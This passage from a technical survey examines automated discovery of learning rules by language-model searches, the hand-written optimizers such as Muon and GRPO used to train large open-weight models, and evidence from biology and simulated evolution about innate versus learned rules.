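However, these scores are generous. They come from the best moment of each training run, and Sygkounas and colleagues report that agents often lost their skill again before the end. The team also tuned the evolved rules' internal numbers separately for each task, including the five new ones, so those five tasks helped to adjust the rules even though they weren't used to write them.

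### DeepMind's search for multi-agent algorithms

Reliable scores are easier to get in small games, where a computer can calculate exactly how good a strategy is. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used such games with AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's system for evolving code with language models. (Zun Li, the lead author, is not the Haoran Li who led the work on RLDiscover.)

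One of their two searches started from counterfactual regret minimization, a method for games with hidden information such as poker. Instead of a neural network, it updates a table that records each action's regret at every decision, which is roughly how much more the player would have earned by choosing that action in the past. The next strategy chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. For example, regrets of 6, 2 and −4 give probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The final strategy is an average of the strategies from all rounds.

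Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the three functions that accumulate regrets, turn them into a strategy and average the strategies. The search scored each program on four games, and the team then tested the best one, VAD-CFR, on 14 others. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games. Exploitability is the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply.

The team then removed parts of the program one at a time. The table shows how much higher exploitability became, converted from their logarithmic scores:

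| Removed part | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of how much regrets fluctuate | 7 times | 1.07 times |
| Extra weight on some new regrets | 9 times | 1.6 times |
| Delay before averaging begins | 180,000 times | 100 times |

Fluctuation tracking, for which VAD-CFR is named, had almost no effect on its performance in new games. The delay before averaging was essential, and it excludes the first 500 of 1,000 rounds so that poor early strategies do not affect the result. A 500-round delay fits the length of the runs used in the search, but a run of 400 rounds would never start averaging.

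The researchers then wrote a shorter version by hand, WOP-CFR, which kept only three of the evolved ideas. Its exploitability was about six times higher than VAD-CFR's on the training games but 24% lower on the test games. VAD-CFR's extra code was overfitted, since it had mostly helped with the games that the search used for scoring. People could fix this because the code was readable enough to see which parts to remove.

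Li and colleagues looked at test scores when deciding what to keep, so the test games were not entirely unseen for WOP-CFR. Three families of games also appear in both the training and test sets, and each result comes from a single run of the search.

### DiscoGen and tests on hidden datasets

Most of these projects built their own tests. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared one. Its program, DiscoGen, generates tasks by choosing a field, the parts of an algorithm that a language-model agent may write, and two separate groups of datasets. The agent can experiment on one group. DiscoGen creates the code for the other group only after the agent has finished, and uses that group for the final score. In one example, the agent writes a loss and a network for reinforcement learning and experiments on the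 Ant robot and the Atari game Freeway. DiscoGen then scores the algorithm on a robot that pushes objects and the survival game Craftax.

DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the tasks combine a modest number of parts and datasets, and 98% of them come from a single field out of the 14.

Goldie and colleagues tested three open language models on a fixed selection called DiscoBench. Each task required either one part of an algorithm or all the editable parts at once. The Elo ratings, as in chess, come from comparing the resulting algorithms on the same dataset:

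| Algorithm's author | Working code, one part | Working code, all parts | Elo, known datasets | Elo, hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (standard baseline) | – | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 892 | 931 |

The baseline leads DeepSeek by 146 points on hidden datasets, so on the usual Elo scale it would win about 70% of comparisons. The baselines were well-known algorithms that the agents could have written themselves. All three models date from 2025, so these numbers are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

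The lead over DeepSeek and Devstral was larger on hidden datasets, which Goldie and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. This evidence is weak, since the lead over GPT-OSS shrank on those datasets. Their experiment with automatically improved prompts is more convincing. A prompt developed on five tasks gave the highest rating on known datasets in familiar fields, at 1063, but only 978 on hidden ones. A prompt developed on 30 tasks scored 1047 on the known datasets and 1067 on the hidden ones, so a researcher who looked only at the known datasets would have chosen the prompt that did worse on hidden ones.

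### Invention and recombination

The most frequent change in RLDiscover's winners was a robust loss for the critic, which appeared in 16 of 17 SAC programs, all five PPO programs and three of four DQN programs. The Huber loss is a typical example. For a prediction error $e$ and a threshold $\delta$, it is

$$L(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & |e| \le \delta \\ \delta\big(|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\big) & |e| > \delta \end{cases}$$

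With $\delta = 1$, an error of 10 gives a gradient of magnitude 1 with respect to the prediction, while $\frac{1}{2}e^2$ alone would give a gradient of magnitude 10. This limit is useful in reinforcement learning because bootstrapped targets are often very inaccurate early in training.

Li and colleagues treat the repeated appearance of robust losses as independent discovery, but DQN already used this kind of loss in 2015, as they note. If a language model was trained on reinforcement learning code, its training data will have included many examples of it. Separate searches that use the same model also share its biases, so agreement between them is weak evidence. The paper's description of the critic-loss component gives Huber loss as an example, though it is unclear whether the prompts did too. The experiments removed parts of the search, not parts of the winning programs, so they do not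 show how much the robust losses helped.

Some details do seem to be new. Nine of the SAC programs adjust the threshold to the recent size of the errors, and one of them also penalizes overestimates more strongly when the two critics disagree. VAD-CFR lets positive and negative regrets fade at different rates, as an earlier hand-written method did, but it goes much further, removing between half and two thirds of every negative regret in each round. Both cases apply an old idea in a new setting or combination.

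*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the edits made in 121 searches on mathematical and programming problems. The most common edit was a change to numerical settings. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were exact copies of lines that the same search had deleted. The final program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting code. The searches used the same method as searches for learning rules, though on different problems, and the results suggest that much of the effort goes into adjusting and restoring existing code.

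Winning programs also need to be read carefully. In three of RLDiscover's four DQN winners, the comments describe a new way of combining two critics as the main improvement, but the DQN training program has only one critic and never runs that code. One PPO winner has a term with the wrong sign, which makes the policy less random instead of more, but the program still beat its baseline.

Rediscovering a known algorithm is stronger evidence of its quality when the search uses random edits. The mutations that led from random formulas to temporal-difference learning carried no knowledge of the literature, although people had chosen the available operations, so the result suggests that temporal-difference learning is a good solution and not just a familiar one. A language model's proposal of a Huber loss doesn't support the same conclusion, because the model may have learned that loss from the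 literature. The ban by Sygkounas and colleagues was meant to force the models away from familiar answers, but it led them to planning with a learned model of the environment, which is also an established approach. The researchers describe their two algorithms as new combinations of existing mechanisms.

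## Which learning rules train today's large models

People wrote the learning rules that developers report using for several of the largest open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, now usually uses Muon for most weights and AdamW for the rest. The reinforcement learning that follows often uses GRPO, a simplified form of PPO.

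### Muon and its variants in open-weight models

Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024. According to *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), they designed it for speedruns, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Within a year it was training a model with a trillion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026), DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and the announcement of Kimi K3 by Kimi (2026) all describe Muon or a variant of it:

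| Model | Date | Weights | Main optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Muon with clipping (MuonClip) |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | Muon, split by attention head |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Muon |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Muon, split by attention head |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 748 billion | Muon, split by attention head |

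DeepSeek-V4's version shows how much people decided. For a weight matrix $W$ of size $n \times m$ with gradient $G_t$, the update is

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_t = (1 - \eta\lambda) W_{t-1} - \eta\gamma\sqrt{\max(n,m)}\;\text{Orth}(\mu M_t + G_t)$$

with momentum $\mu = 0.95$, weight decay $\lambda = 0.1$ and learning rate $\eta$. The square root cancels the effect of the matrix's size, so the typical change in a weight is $\gamma\eta$. DeepSeek set $\gamma$ to 0.18 so that it could reuse its learning rates from AdamW, which makes switching optimizers much easier.

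Exact orthogonalization would be slow, so Muon approximates it by applying a polynomial repeatedly. Each step changes the strength $s$ of every direction in the matrix to $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. DeepSeek uses one set of coefficients for the first eight steps and another for the last two. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, then jumps between about 0.7 and 1.1 until the last two steps bring it to 1.00.

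Kimi K2's developers also had to modify Muon. A language model's attention layers combine information from different tokens, using scores that come from multiplying "queries" by "keys". Under Muon these scores can grow until training becomes unstable, so the developers added a rule called QK-Clip. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that the rule checks the largest score $S_{\max}$ in each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer. If that score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the rule multiplies the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S_{\max}}$. With a threshold of 100 and a score of 400, both sets of weights shrink by half and the score falls to 100. Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

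Zhipu AI found a different fix while working on another problem. Its memory-saving form of attention performed worse than the standard form under Muon, scoring 48.9 against 53.3 on the reasoning benchmark BBH. Orthogonalizing each head's weights separately raised the BBH score to 51.8 and kept the attention scores stable without clipping. The team writes that this matched standard attention, which slightly overstates the result, since the score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 46.2 to 45.0. DeepSeek-V4 avoids unstable attention scores by normalizing the queries and keys.

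DeepSeek later changed the optimizer again to save memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has lookup tables with 196 billion weights, and Adam would store two running averages for each weight. The new update stores only one. It repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the averaged gradient until they all have about the same typical size. DeepSeek reports that the new update also trains better than Adam. DeepSeek still uses AdamW for biases, scaling factors and normalization weights.

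### GRPO and the missing critic

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) names PPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) as the main frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models. John Schulman and colleagues published PPO in 2017, and Zhihong Shao and colleagues published GRPO in 2024.

PPO needs a critic, and *SALT* (2026) describes why this is awkward for language models. The critic is often a second model about as large as the first. It also has to estimate a value for every token, although the reward usually arrives only for the complete answer. GRPO removes the critic and compares several answers to the same question. In the form given by *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), the advantage of answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

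$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \xi}$$

where $\xi$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a bad step in a correct answer gets credit too. If all four answers earn the same reward, all the advantages are zero. The rest of the rule is PPO's clipped objective and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

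DeepSeek-V4's developers used GRPO to train separate specialist models, then distilled the specialists' skills into one model. They kept this recipe for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and write that its post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation". The improvements came from automated pipelines that produce more training data and tasks.

DeepSeek-V4's reinforcement learning uses a learned reward for tasks without a simple right answer. The model being trained also judges the answers, and reinforcement learning improves its judgement. The formula that turns this reward into weight changes is still written by hand, and this formula is the part that discovered RL rules replace.

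### The gain over well-tuned AdamW

Claims about Muon's advantage over AdamW vary widely. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), which compared 11 optimizers, notes that Muon's original speedrun showed a speed-up of 1.3 (about 23% fewer training steps), while a later test by Kimi's developers showed a speed-up of 2 (half the steps). The paper traces much of the difference to the baseline. Kimi's AdamW runs used unusually low learning rates, and another part of the comparison stopped before the learning rate had fully decayed, which may favour Muon.

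The same study measured SOAP, a hand-written optimizer that uses more information about the loss's curvature than Adam. On models with 300 million and 520 million weights, SOAP sped up training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, slightly less than the 1.4 its developers had claimed. A gain of this size saves a lot of money in a large training run, but it's much smaller than you would expect from the headlines.

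In *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), every Muon variant reached a lower loss than AdamW at 287 million, 539 million and 1.39 billion weights. But these models were trained on only three to four tokens per weight, compared with a common guideline of 20. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, optimizers that treat weights as matrices may have a larger advantage in such short runs.

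The best evidence at larger scale comes from *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which tested models with several billion weights on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. They also stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batches came close to that size, reaching 94.4 million tokens. Spreading training over many chips requires large batches, so Muon could be the better choice for this even where its speed-up with small batches is modest.

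Results for Muon are less favourable on small models. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW from identical starting weights on two language models and two image models. Given the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. Given the same amount of time, AdamW did better on the language models, because Muon's update took over half of the training time in the software used. Muon was also harder to tune. With a randomly chosen setting, Muon did 13.66% worse on the study's validation measure than with the best setting, compared with 7.52% worse for AdamW.

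Muon's advantage also shrinks after pretraining. For fine-tuning on example answers, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon needed its own range of learning rates and even then its gain was narrow. For reinforcement learning with agents, *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concluded that researchers should compare complete recipes, including update scale, learning rate and regularization.

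*Tight Complexity*, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* and the fine-tuning study compared only hand-written optimizers, so the evidence for learned optimizers on language models still comes mainly from their developers.

### Automated searches in production

In at least one documented case, an automated search changed the learning rule of a production model. Google used the resulting optimizer, Lion, to train a model for search advertisements, which was not a language model.

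Other searches change something related to the learning rule but not the rule itself, and developers' announcements can make the two hard to tell apart. A simple test is whether the same gradients would now produce a different change in the weights. Kimi's developers write that, late in the project, an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's work optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on the chips. A faster kernel produces the same update sooner, apart from rounding, so this work automated part of the engineering but did not change the learning rule.

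Zhipu AI's search for an attention pattern also changed the network's design rather than its learning rule. On a 9-billion-weight model, the team looked for layers that could work with only a short window of recent text. On a benchmark with 128,000-token inputs, the pattern it found scored 54.0, compared with 6.5 for a simple alternating pattern and 75.3 for full attention. GLM-5 itself uses a different method. DeepSeek's automated pipelines change the training data. A search for the best learning rate comes closer to discovering a learning rule, since it changes the size of each step, but the formula still comes from people.

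These examples come from companies that publish a lot, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the optimizers and objectives behind their strongest models. Kimi's developers rank Kimi K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best-documented training rules are not the ones used for the strongest models. A closed developer could use a learned optimizer, or a formula that a language model proposed, without anyone outside knowing. Open technical reports usually give the final formula and the reason for it, but little about how the idea arose.

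### What holds learned rules back

Moudgil and colleagues blame the limited use of learned optimizers on poor transfer and expensive meta-training. The second cause has lost much of its force, since their own Celo2 needed only 4.5 GPU-hours. Transfer is still a serious problem because the distance to a production run is so large:

| | Celo2's largest language test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
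| Weights | 1.3 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Training tokens | about 13 billion | 33 trillion |

DeepSeek's run also took at least 350,000 steps, seven times the 50,000 in Celo2's image classification test. Moudgil and colleagues ran their language experiments in 32-bit precision to keep rounding problems separate from problems with the optimizer, whereas large developers store and compute many numbers in 8 bits or fewer. These differences don't show that Celo2 would fail. Muon had to make a similar jump in scale, and tests at intermediate sizes could settle the question, but they would need funding.

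Memory is another obstacle, because Celo2 stores four running averages per weight and Muon stores only one. For 1.6 trillion weights at four bytes per number, the difference is about 19 terabytes. Lower precision might reduce this, though Moudgil and colleagues left that for future work. DeepSeek redesigned an update partly to save a single average per weight, which suggests that developers take memory use seriously. Celo2's extra computing time is probably less of a barrier, since most of it comes from the orthogonalization that Muon's users already accept.

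A failed run on thousands of chips is extremely expensive, which favours rules that engineers understand. DeepSeek-V4 had repeated loss spikes during training, and going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. The team traced the spikes to extreme values in the layers that send each token to different parts of the network. It found two fixes, one of which adds about 20% to the training time while active, but doesn't fully understand why they work. As far as the team could tell, Muon did not cause the spikes. A learned optimizer would have been another possible cause to check, and much harder to inspect than a two-line formula. Kimi K2's developers could repair Muon with QK-Clip because they knew which quantity was growing.

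The strongest reason developers don't train large models with learned optimizers may be that hand-designed optimizers have improved. A learned optimizer that beats AdamW no longer offers much to a developer who already uses Muon. Celo2 nearly tied with Muon on a small language model, and Muon beat the ELO version of Celo2 at 1.3 billion weights. Muon's gain over AdamW was large enough to justify switching, but no learned optimizer has yet shown a comparable gain over Muon.

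Discovered RL rules are mismatched with large language models in a more basic way. GRPO spread partly because it removed the critic, while Disco103 needs a value estimate and many other predictions, including some for each possible action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, but DeepSeek-V4 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so Disco103 would probably need a redesign before anyone could test it on such a model.

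## Evidence from biology and from simulated evolution

Evolution produced the brain's learning rules, whereas people write the ones behind today's largest models. Animals also inherit some finished skills and a set of goals. This is evidence against the common view that genes build only the machinery for learning and experience supplies the rest, though simple arithmetic about storage supports part of that view.

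### How much a genome can store

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, which gives about 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the genome contained nothing but wiring instructions, it would have only one bit for every 16,000 synapses.

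A list of connections would need far more than that, because it has to identify the neuron each synapse leads to, and picking one neuron out of 10 billion takes about 33 bits. For 100 trillion synapses this comes to about 400 terabytes, over 500,000 times the size of the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues use rounder numbers, find a gap of five to six orders of magnitude for the human cortex alone, and call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Mice have the same problem. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a plain list of a mouse brain's connections would take roughly 10 terabytes.

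A genome can hold enough information to specify every connection in a very small nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of all its possible connections needs about 90,000 bits, plus a few more per connection for the strengths. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, while the human brain is vastly larger.

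A genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, but it could still encode innate circuits, because a short rule can generate a large structure. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres can also find their partners by the molecules on the partners' surfaces, and many brain regions repeat similar modules. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that the family tree of dividing cells leaves gradients of gene activity across the brain, which growing fibres can follow.

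The genome's capacity of 0.8 gigabytes is plenty for compact programs of this kind, even though only part of the genome can concern the brain. At four bytes each, Disco103's meta-parameters would take up about 3 megabytes, less than half a percent of that capacity.

### Innate skills and compressed wiring

Animals have innate circuits for specific tasks. Rats fear the smell of foxes without having met one. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the examples of mice that react to looming shapes and newly hatched turtles that head for the sea. These are cases of innate knowledge in the ordinary sense, since the turtle knows where to go without having to learn it.

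Shuvaev and colleagues asked how much skill a small genome could encode. They used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller one as its "genome". Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The training procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train the large network on the task for a short time.
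2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximations.

They then tested the large network with its generated weights and no further training:

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy without further training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
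| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On the video game BeamRider, performance without further training stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. A compact code can therefore store both a skill and the ability to learn one.

A human brain would still need more than a hundred times as much compression. These networks were also easy to compress, since standard pruning methods can often remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss in performance. The second step copies what the network has learned into its genome, which animals cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents acquired, but argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution.

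The stored skill was quite specific. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. When the training used photographs, the first layers helped a new network learn to read house numbers, but the last layers made it learn more slowly than a random start. On the original photographs, the compressed network started at a higher level but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level.

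Innate skill helps animals survive early life. In Shuvaev and colleagues' simple model of survival, an animal that acts correctly with probability $c$ survives each time step with probability $1 - \alpha(1-c)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an animal that starts at 94% correct has an 89% chance of surviving 20 steps, and one that starts at 10% has a 15% chance, if neither learns anything. In their simulation, animals with high innate skill replaced pure learners within several dozen generations. They acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

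### What experience supplies

Much of what people know can't be innate. A child learns German or English depending on which language they hear, and writing is too recent for evolution to have built a circuit for reading any particular script. Even some regular structures in the cortex may depend on activity. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that simple use-dependent rules can produce the orientation columns of the visual cortex, which are groups of neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle.

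*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, a 1990 paper by Keesing and Stork, describes how genes specify coarse features of a nervous system and experience refines them, drawing on an environment that contains more information than genes can hold.

The storage argument supports this picture less directly than it may seem to. If an adult brain's wiring contains more than 6.2 billion bits of information, the excess did not come from the genome, but it need not have come from learning either. Chance also affects how neurons grow, so identical genomes in identical surroundings would produce somewhat different brains, and some of the detail may have no function. Researchers have to study brains to find out how much of the wiring holds learned content, because they can't work it out from the number of base pairs.

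The genome could also contribute little information and still have a large effect. For example, a few thousand bits that make an animal afraid of snakes or attentive to faces will change what it experiences, and therefore what it learns.

### Innate rewards

Besides learning machinery and finished skills, genes specify what counts as good or bad for the animal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) call these primary rewards and treat them as hard-wired by evolution. An animal then learns which places and actions lead to them.

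They define the best reward function $r^*$ for a given learner as the one whose owners end up fittest on average:

$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{r,E})\big]$$

Here $E$ is an environment, $h_{r,E}$ is the whole life of an agent that learns from reward $r$ in that environment, and $F$ is the agent's fitness, which it never experiences.

In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The locations change from one lifetime to the next, so the agent has to learn them by Q-learning, the method that DQN applies with a neural network. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one led to the highest fitness:

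| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore receives 0.04 less reward if it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because agents penalized too heavily for thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

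The second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was hidden in boxes, but in one version it appeared only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward function gave reward for opening boxes from the beginning, so agents had already learned to open them when the food arrived. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

A reward function that differs from fitness can thus produce fitter agents than one that matches it. It is also very compact, with only four numbers in the first experiment, so it would pass easily through the genomic bottleneck. However, Singh and colleagues found their rewards by testing every candidate on a coarse grid of values, so the experiments show which rewards selection would favour but not whether evolution would find them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates a process closer to natural evolution,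 in which agents inherit a reward function from a parent and reproduce or die according to their age and energy, with no central ranking by fitness.

### An evolved learning rule

Evolution can also act on the learning rule itself. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, tested this with networks that had one layer of connections and one output. Each connection changed according to four local quantities: its input $a$, the network's output $o$, the correct answer $t$ and the connection's current weight $w$. The genome determined how these combined:

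$$\Delta w = k_0\,(k_1 w + k_2 a + k_3 o + k_4 t + k_5 wa + k_6 wo + k_7 wt + k_8 ao + k_9 at + k_{10} ot)$$

Five bits encoded the overall scale $k_0$. Three bits encoded each of the other coefficients, one for the sign and two for a size of 0, 1, 2 or 4. The genome had 35 bits in total, so about 34 billion different genomes were possible.

Each run started with 40 random genomes. To score a genome, Chalmers created a network with random weights for each of 20 tasks, used the rule the genome encoded to train it for ten passes through the examples, and measured its accuracy. Fitter genomes left more copies, most of which exchanged sections with another genome, and every bit had a 1% chance of flipping. After 1,000 generations, the best rules from ten runs had an average fitness of 92.3%, where chance performance is 50%.

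Two of those ten runs rediscovered the delta rule, a classic method from before the era of deep networks. In the better case the evolved formula was

$$\Delta w = 4a\,(t - o)$$

If an input is 1, the correct output is 1 and the actual output is 0.3, the input's weight goes up by 2.8. If the output is already correct, the weight doesn't change. This rule had a fitness of 98.0%. The other copy used smaller steps and reached 89.6%. Two more runs found closely related rules, one of which scored 98.3%.

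Chalmers knew that the delta rule would suit these networks and chose an encoding that could express it. The search still had to find the rule, with at most 40,000 evaluations per run. But the experiment gives little idea of how hard it would be to evolve a rule in a space that nobody had designed around a known solution.

Rules that evolved on more tasks generalized better. Chalmers tested the evolved rules on ten tasks that had not been used to evolve them. Rules evolved on 20 tasks scored 91.9% on the new tasks, almost the same as on the original ones. Rules evolved on a single task scored 89.7% on that task but only 53% on new ones. Evolving the rules on about ten tasks was enough to close most of the gap.

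A learning rule can contain information about a specific task even if every network starts with random weights and the genome cannot store any weights. One of Chalmers's tasks shows how this could happen. The correct answer is 0 for eleven of its twelve examples, so a rule that lowers the weight of every active input would score about 92% without using the correct answers. The same rule would fail on tasks where most answers are 1.

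Chalmers concludes that constant environments favour innate mechanisms and varied ones favour general learning. He cautions that his simulated genomes encoded no initial structure, whereas real genomes encode a lot.

### How learning guides evolution

The boundary between innate and learned can also move over generations. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated organisms with 20 possible connections and a gene for each. A gene could fix its connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it for learning to set. Only one combination of all 20 connections improved fitness, and the rest were equally useless.

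Without learning, evolution would have to find one combination out of about a million by chance. Even if an organism had that combination, mating with a different organism would probably break it up in the offspring. The simulation without learning never solved the problem.

With learning, each organism tried random switch settings throughout its life and kept the right ones if it found them. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches needs about 1,000 attempts on average, while one with 15 correct genes and five switches needs about 32. Organisms with more correct genes were therefore more likely to succeed, and correct genes spread even though no organism passed on its switch settings. In a later commentary, Houghton explains that learning makes a partial set of correct genes valuable when it would otherwise be worthless.

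This is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Abilities that ancestors had to learn can become innate through ordinary selection. Selection for innate settings weakens near the end, because an organism with two switches left to learn needs only about four attempts.

Hinton and Nowlan also explain why evolution can't transfer learned settings directly to the genes. An organism would have to work out which genetic changes would make development and learning produce the desired brain, which amounts to running a complicated and partly random process backwards. But their organisms do need an innate way to recognize success, because otherwise they wouldn't know when to stop changing the switches.

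The example is extreme on purpose. If small genetic improvements usually bring small gains in fitness, evolution can make progress without help from learning, and the Baldwin effect matters much less. Hinton and Nowlan do not say which case is closer to nature.

### Evolved starting weights

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) evolve the starting weights of neural networks. In each generation, every network trains briefly by gradient descent and is then scored on its performance. The best networks become parents, but their offspring inherit the weights from before training, with random noise added.

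After 2,000 generations of this, the evolved network was no better at balancing a pole than an untrained one. It kept the pole up for 5.3 steps on average, compared with 6.9 for the untrained network and the maximum of 1,000 for networks trained by gradient descent or by an ordinary genetic algorithm. On a second task, which links items such as plants and animals to their attributes, the evolved networks were also no better after 4,000 generations, but they had become much easier to train. Starting from them, gradient descent reached the target in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 from an ordinary random start.

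The journal *eLife* published the preprint *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* in August 2026 and assessed the study as useful but its evidence as incomplete. One reviewer raises the storage problem again, doubting that organisms could inherit a full set of weights, and would have preferred selection across many tasks. The other considers the method a rediscovery because it closely resembles MAML and an existing version of MAML with an evolutionary outer loop. This reviewer also suspects that the evolved weights merely separate the network's internal representations of the items, which would make the problem easier for gradient descent.

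The first reviewer also asks how much selection contributes, and proposes a comparison that alternates brief training with noise. A control that chooses parents at random would isolate the effect of selection better, because the method discards the trained weights. Thousands of rounds of added noise could change the typical size of the weights, and that alone might speed up training. Shuvaev and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shuffled their generated weights. Shuffling removed the network's knowledge of digits, so it started at chance, but it still learned markedly faster than usual.

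### A test bed for nativism and empiricism

Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether the mind starts with substantial innate knowledge, as nativists hold, or gains nearly all its knowledge through general-purpose learning, as empiricists hold. The success of neural networks seems to favour empiricism. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer objects that engineers build empiricist assumptions into these networks by starting from random weights and choosing the learning rule themselves. Grimmer argues that such a network can't explain the mind's origins, just as a submarine can't explain fish, though a robot fish built for the purpose might help.

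Grimmer's robot fish is an outer loop that can change both the starting weights and the learning rule, so that selection decides between innate knowledge and better learning. In his model of childhood, a young bird faces a series of predators, and each failure to identify one carries a small risk $\epsilon$ of death. If it would have $c$ offspring on average after surviving, and fails $N_F$ times, then

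$$\log F = \log c + N_F \log(1-\epsilon)$$

If each failure carries a 1% risk of death, a bird that fails 100 times has a 37% chance of surviving, and one that fails 50 times has a 61% chance. In this calculation, avoiding a failure improves the bird's chance of survival equally whether it does so through innate knowledge or fast learning.

Grimmer also derives how such a population changes. Although mutations are random, selection moves the average genotype $\phi_g$ in generation $g$ uphill:

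$$\phi_{g+1} = \phi_g + \sigma_g^2\, \nabla \log F(\phi_g) + \xi_g$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the genetic variance of the group and $\xi_g$ is random noise from following only part of the population. This is a noisy form of gradient ascent, which would let researchers simulate evolution with ordinary machine learning software. The derivation assumes asexual reproduction, a genotype made of continuous numbers, and a group so similar genetically that fitness has a simple shape across it.

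The way the genotype encodes the network determines whether the test is neutral between innate knowledge and learning. A genotype with one number for every starting weight can store far more innate knowledge than a real genome could, which will bias the result towards nativism. Encoding a small network that generates the weights, as Shuvaev and colleagues did, would be fairer. Chalmers's experiment favoured learning, because his genomes could encode only a learning rule.

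Simulations of this kind can show that a process is possible. Hinton and Nowlan needed only one working example to refute the inference that learning can't guide evolution if learned traits aren't inherited. Simulations can also show how conditions affect the outcome, as Chalmers did with the number of tasks. They can't show that real brains evolved under those conditions. For that, biologists would have to measure how genes affect wiring, how variable ancestral environments were, and how much animals can do before any relevant experience.

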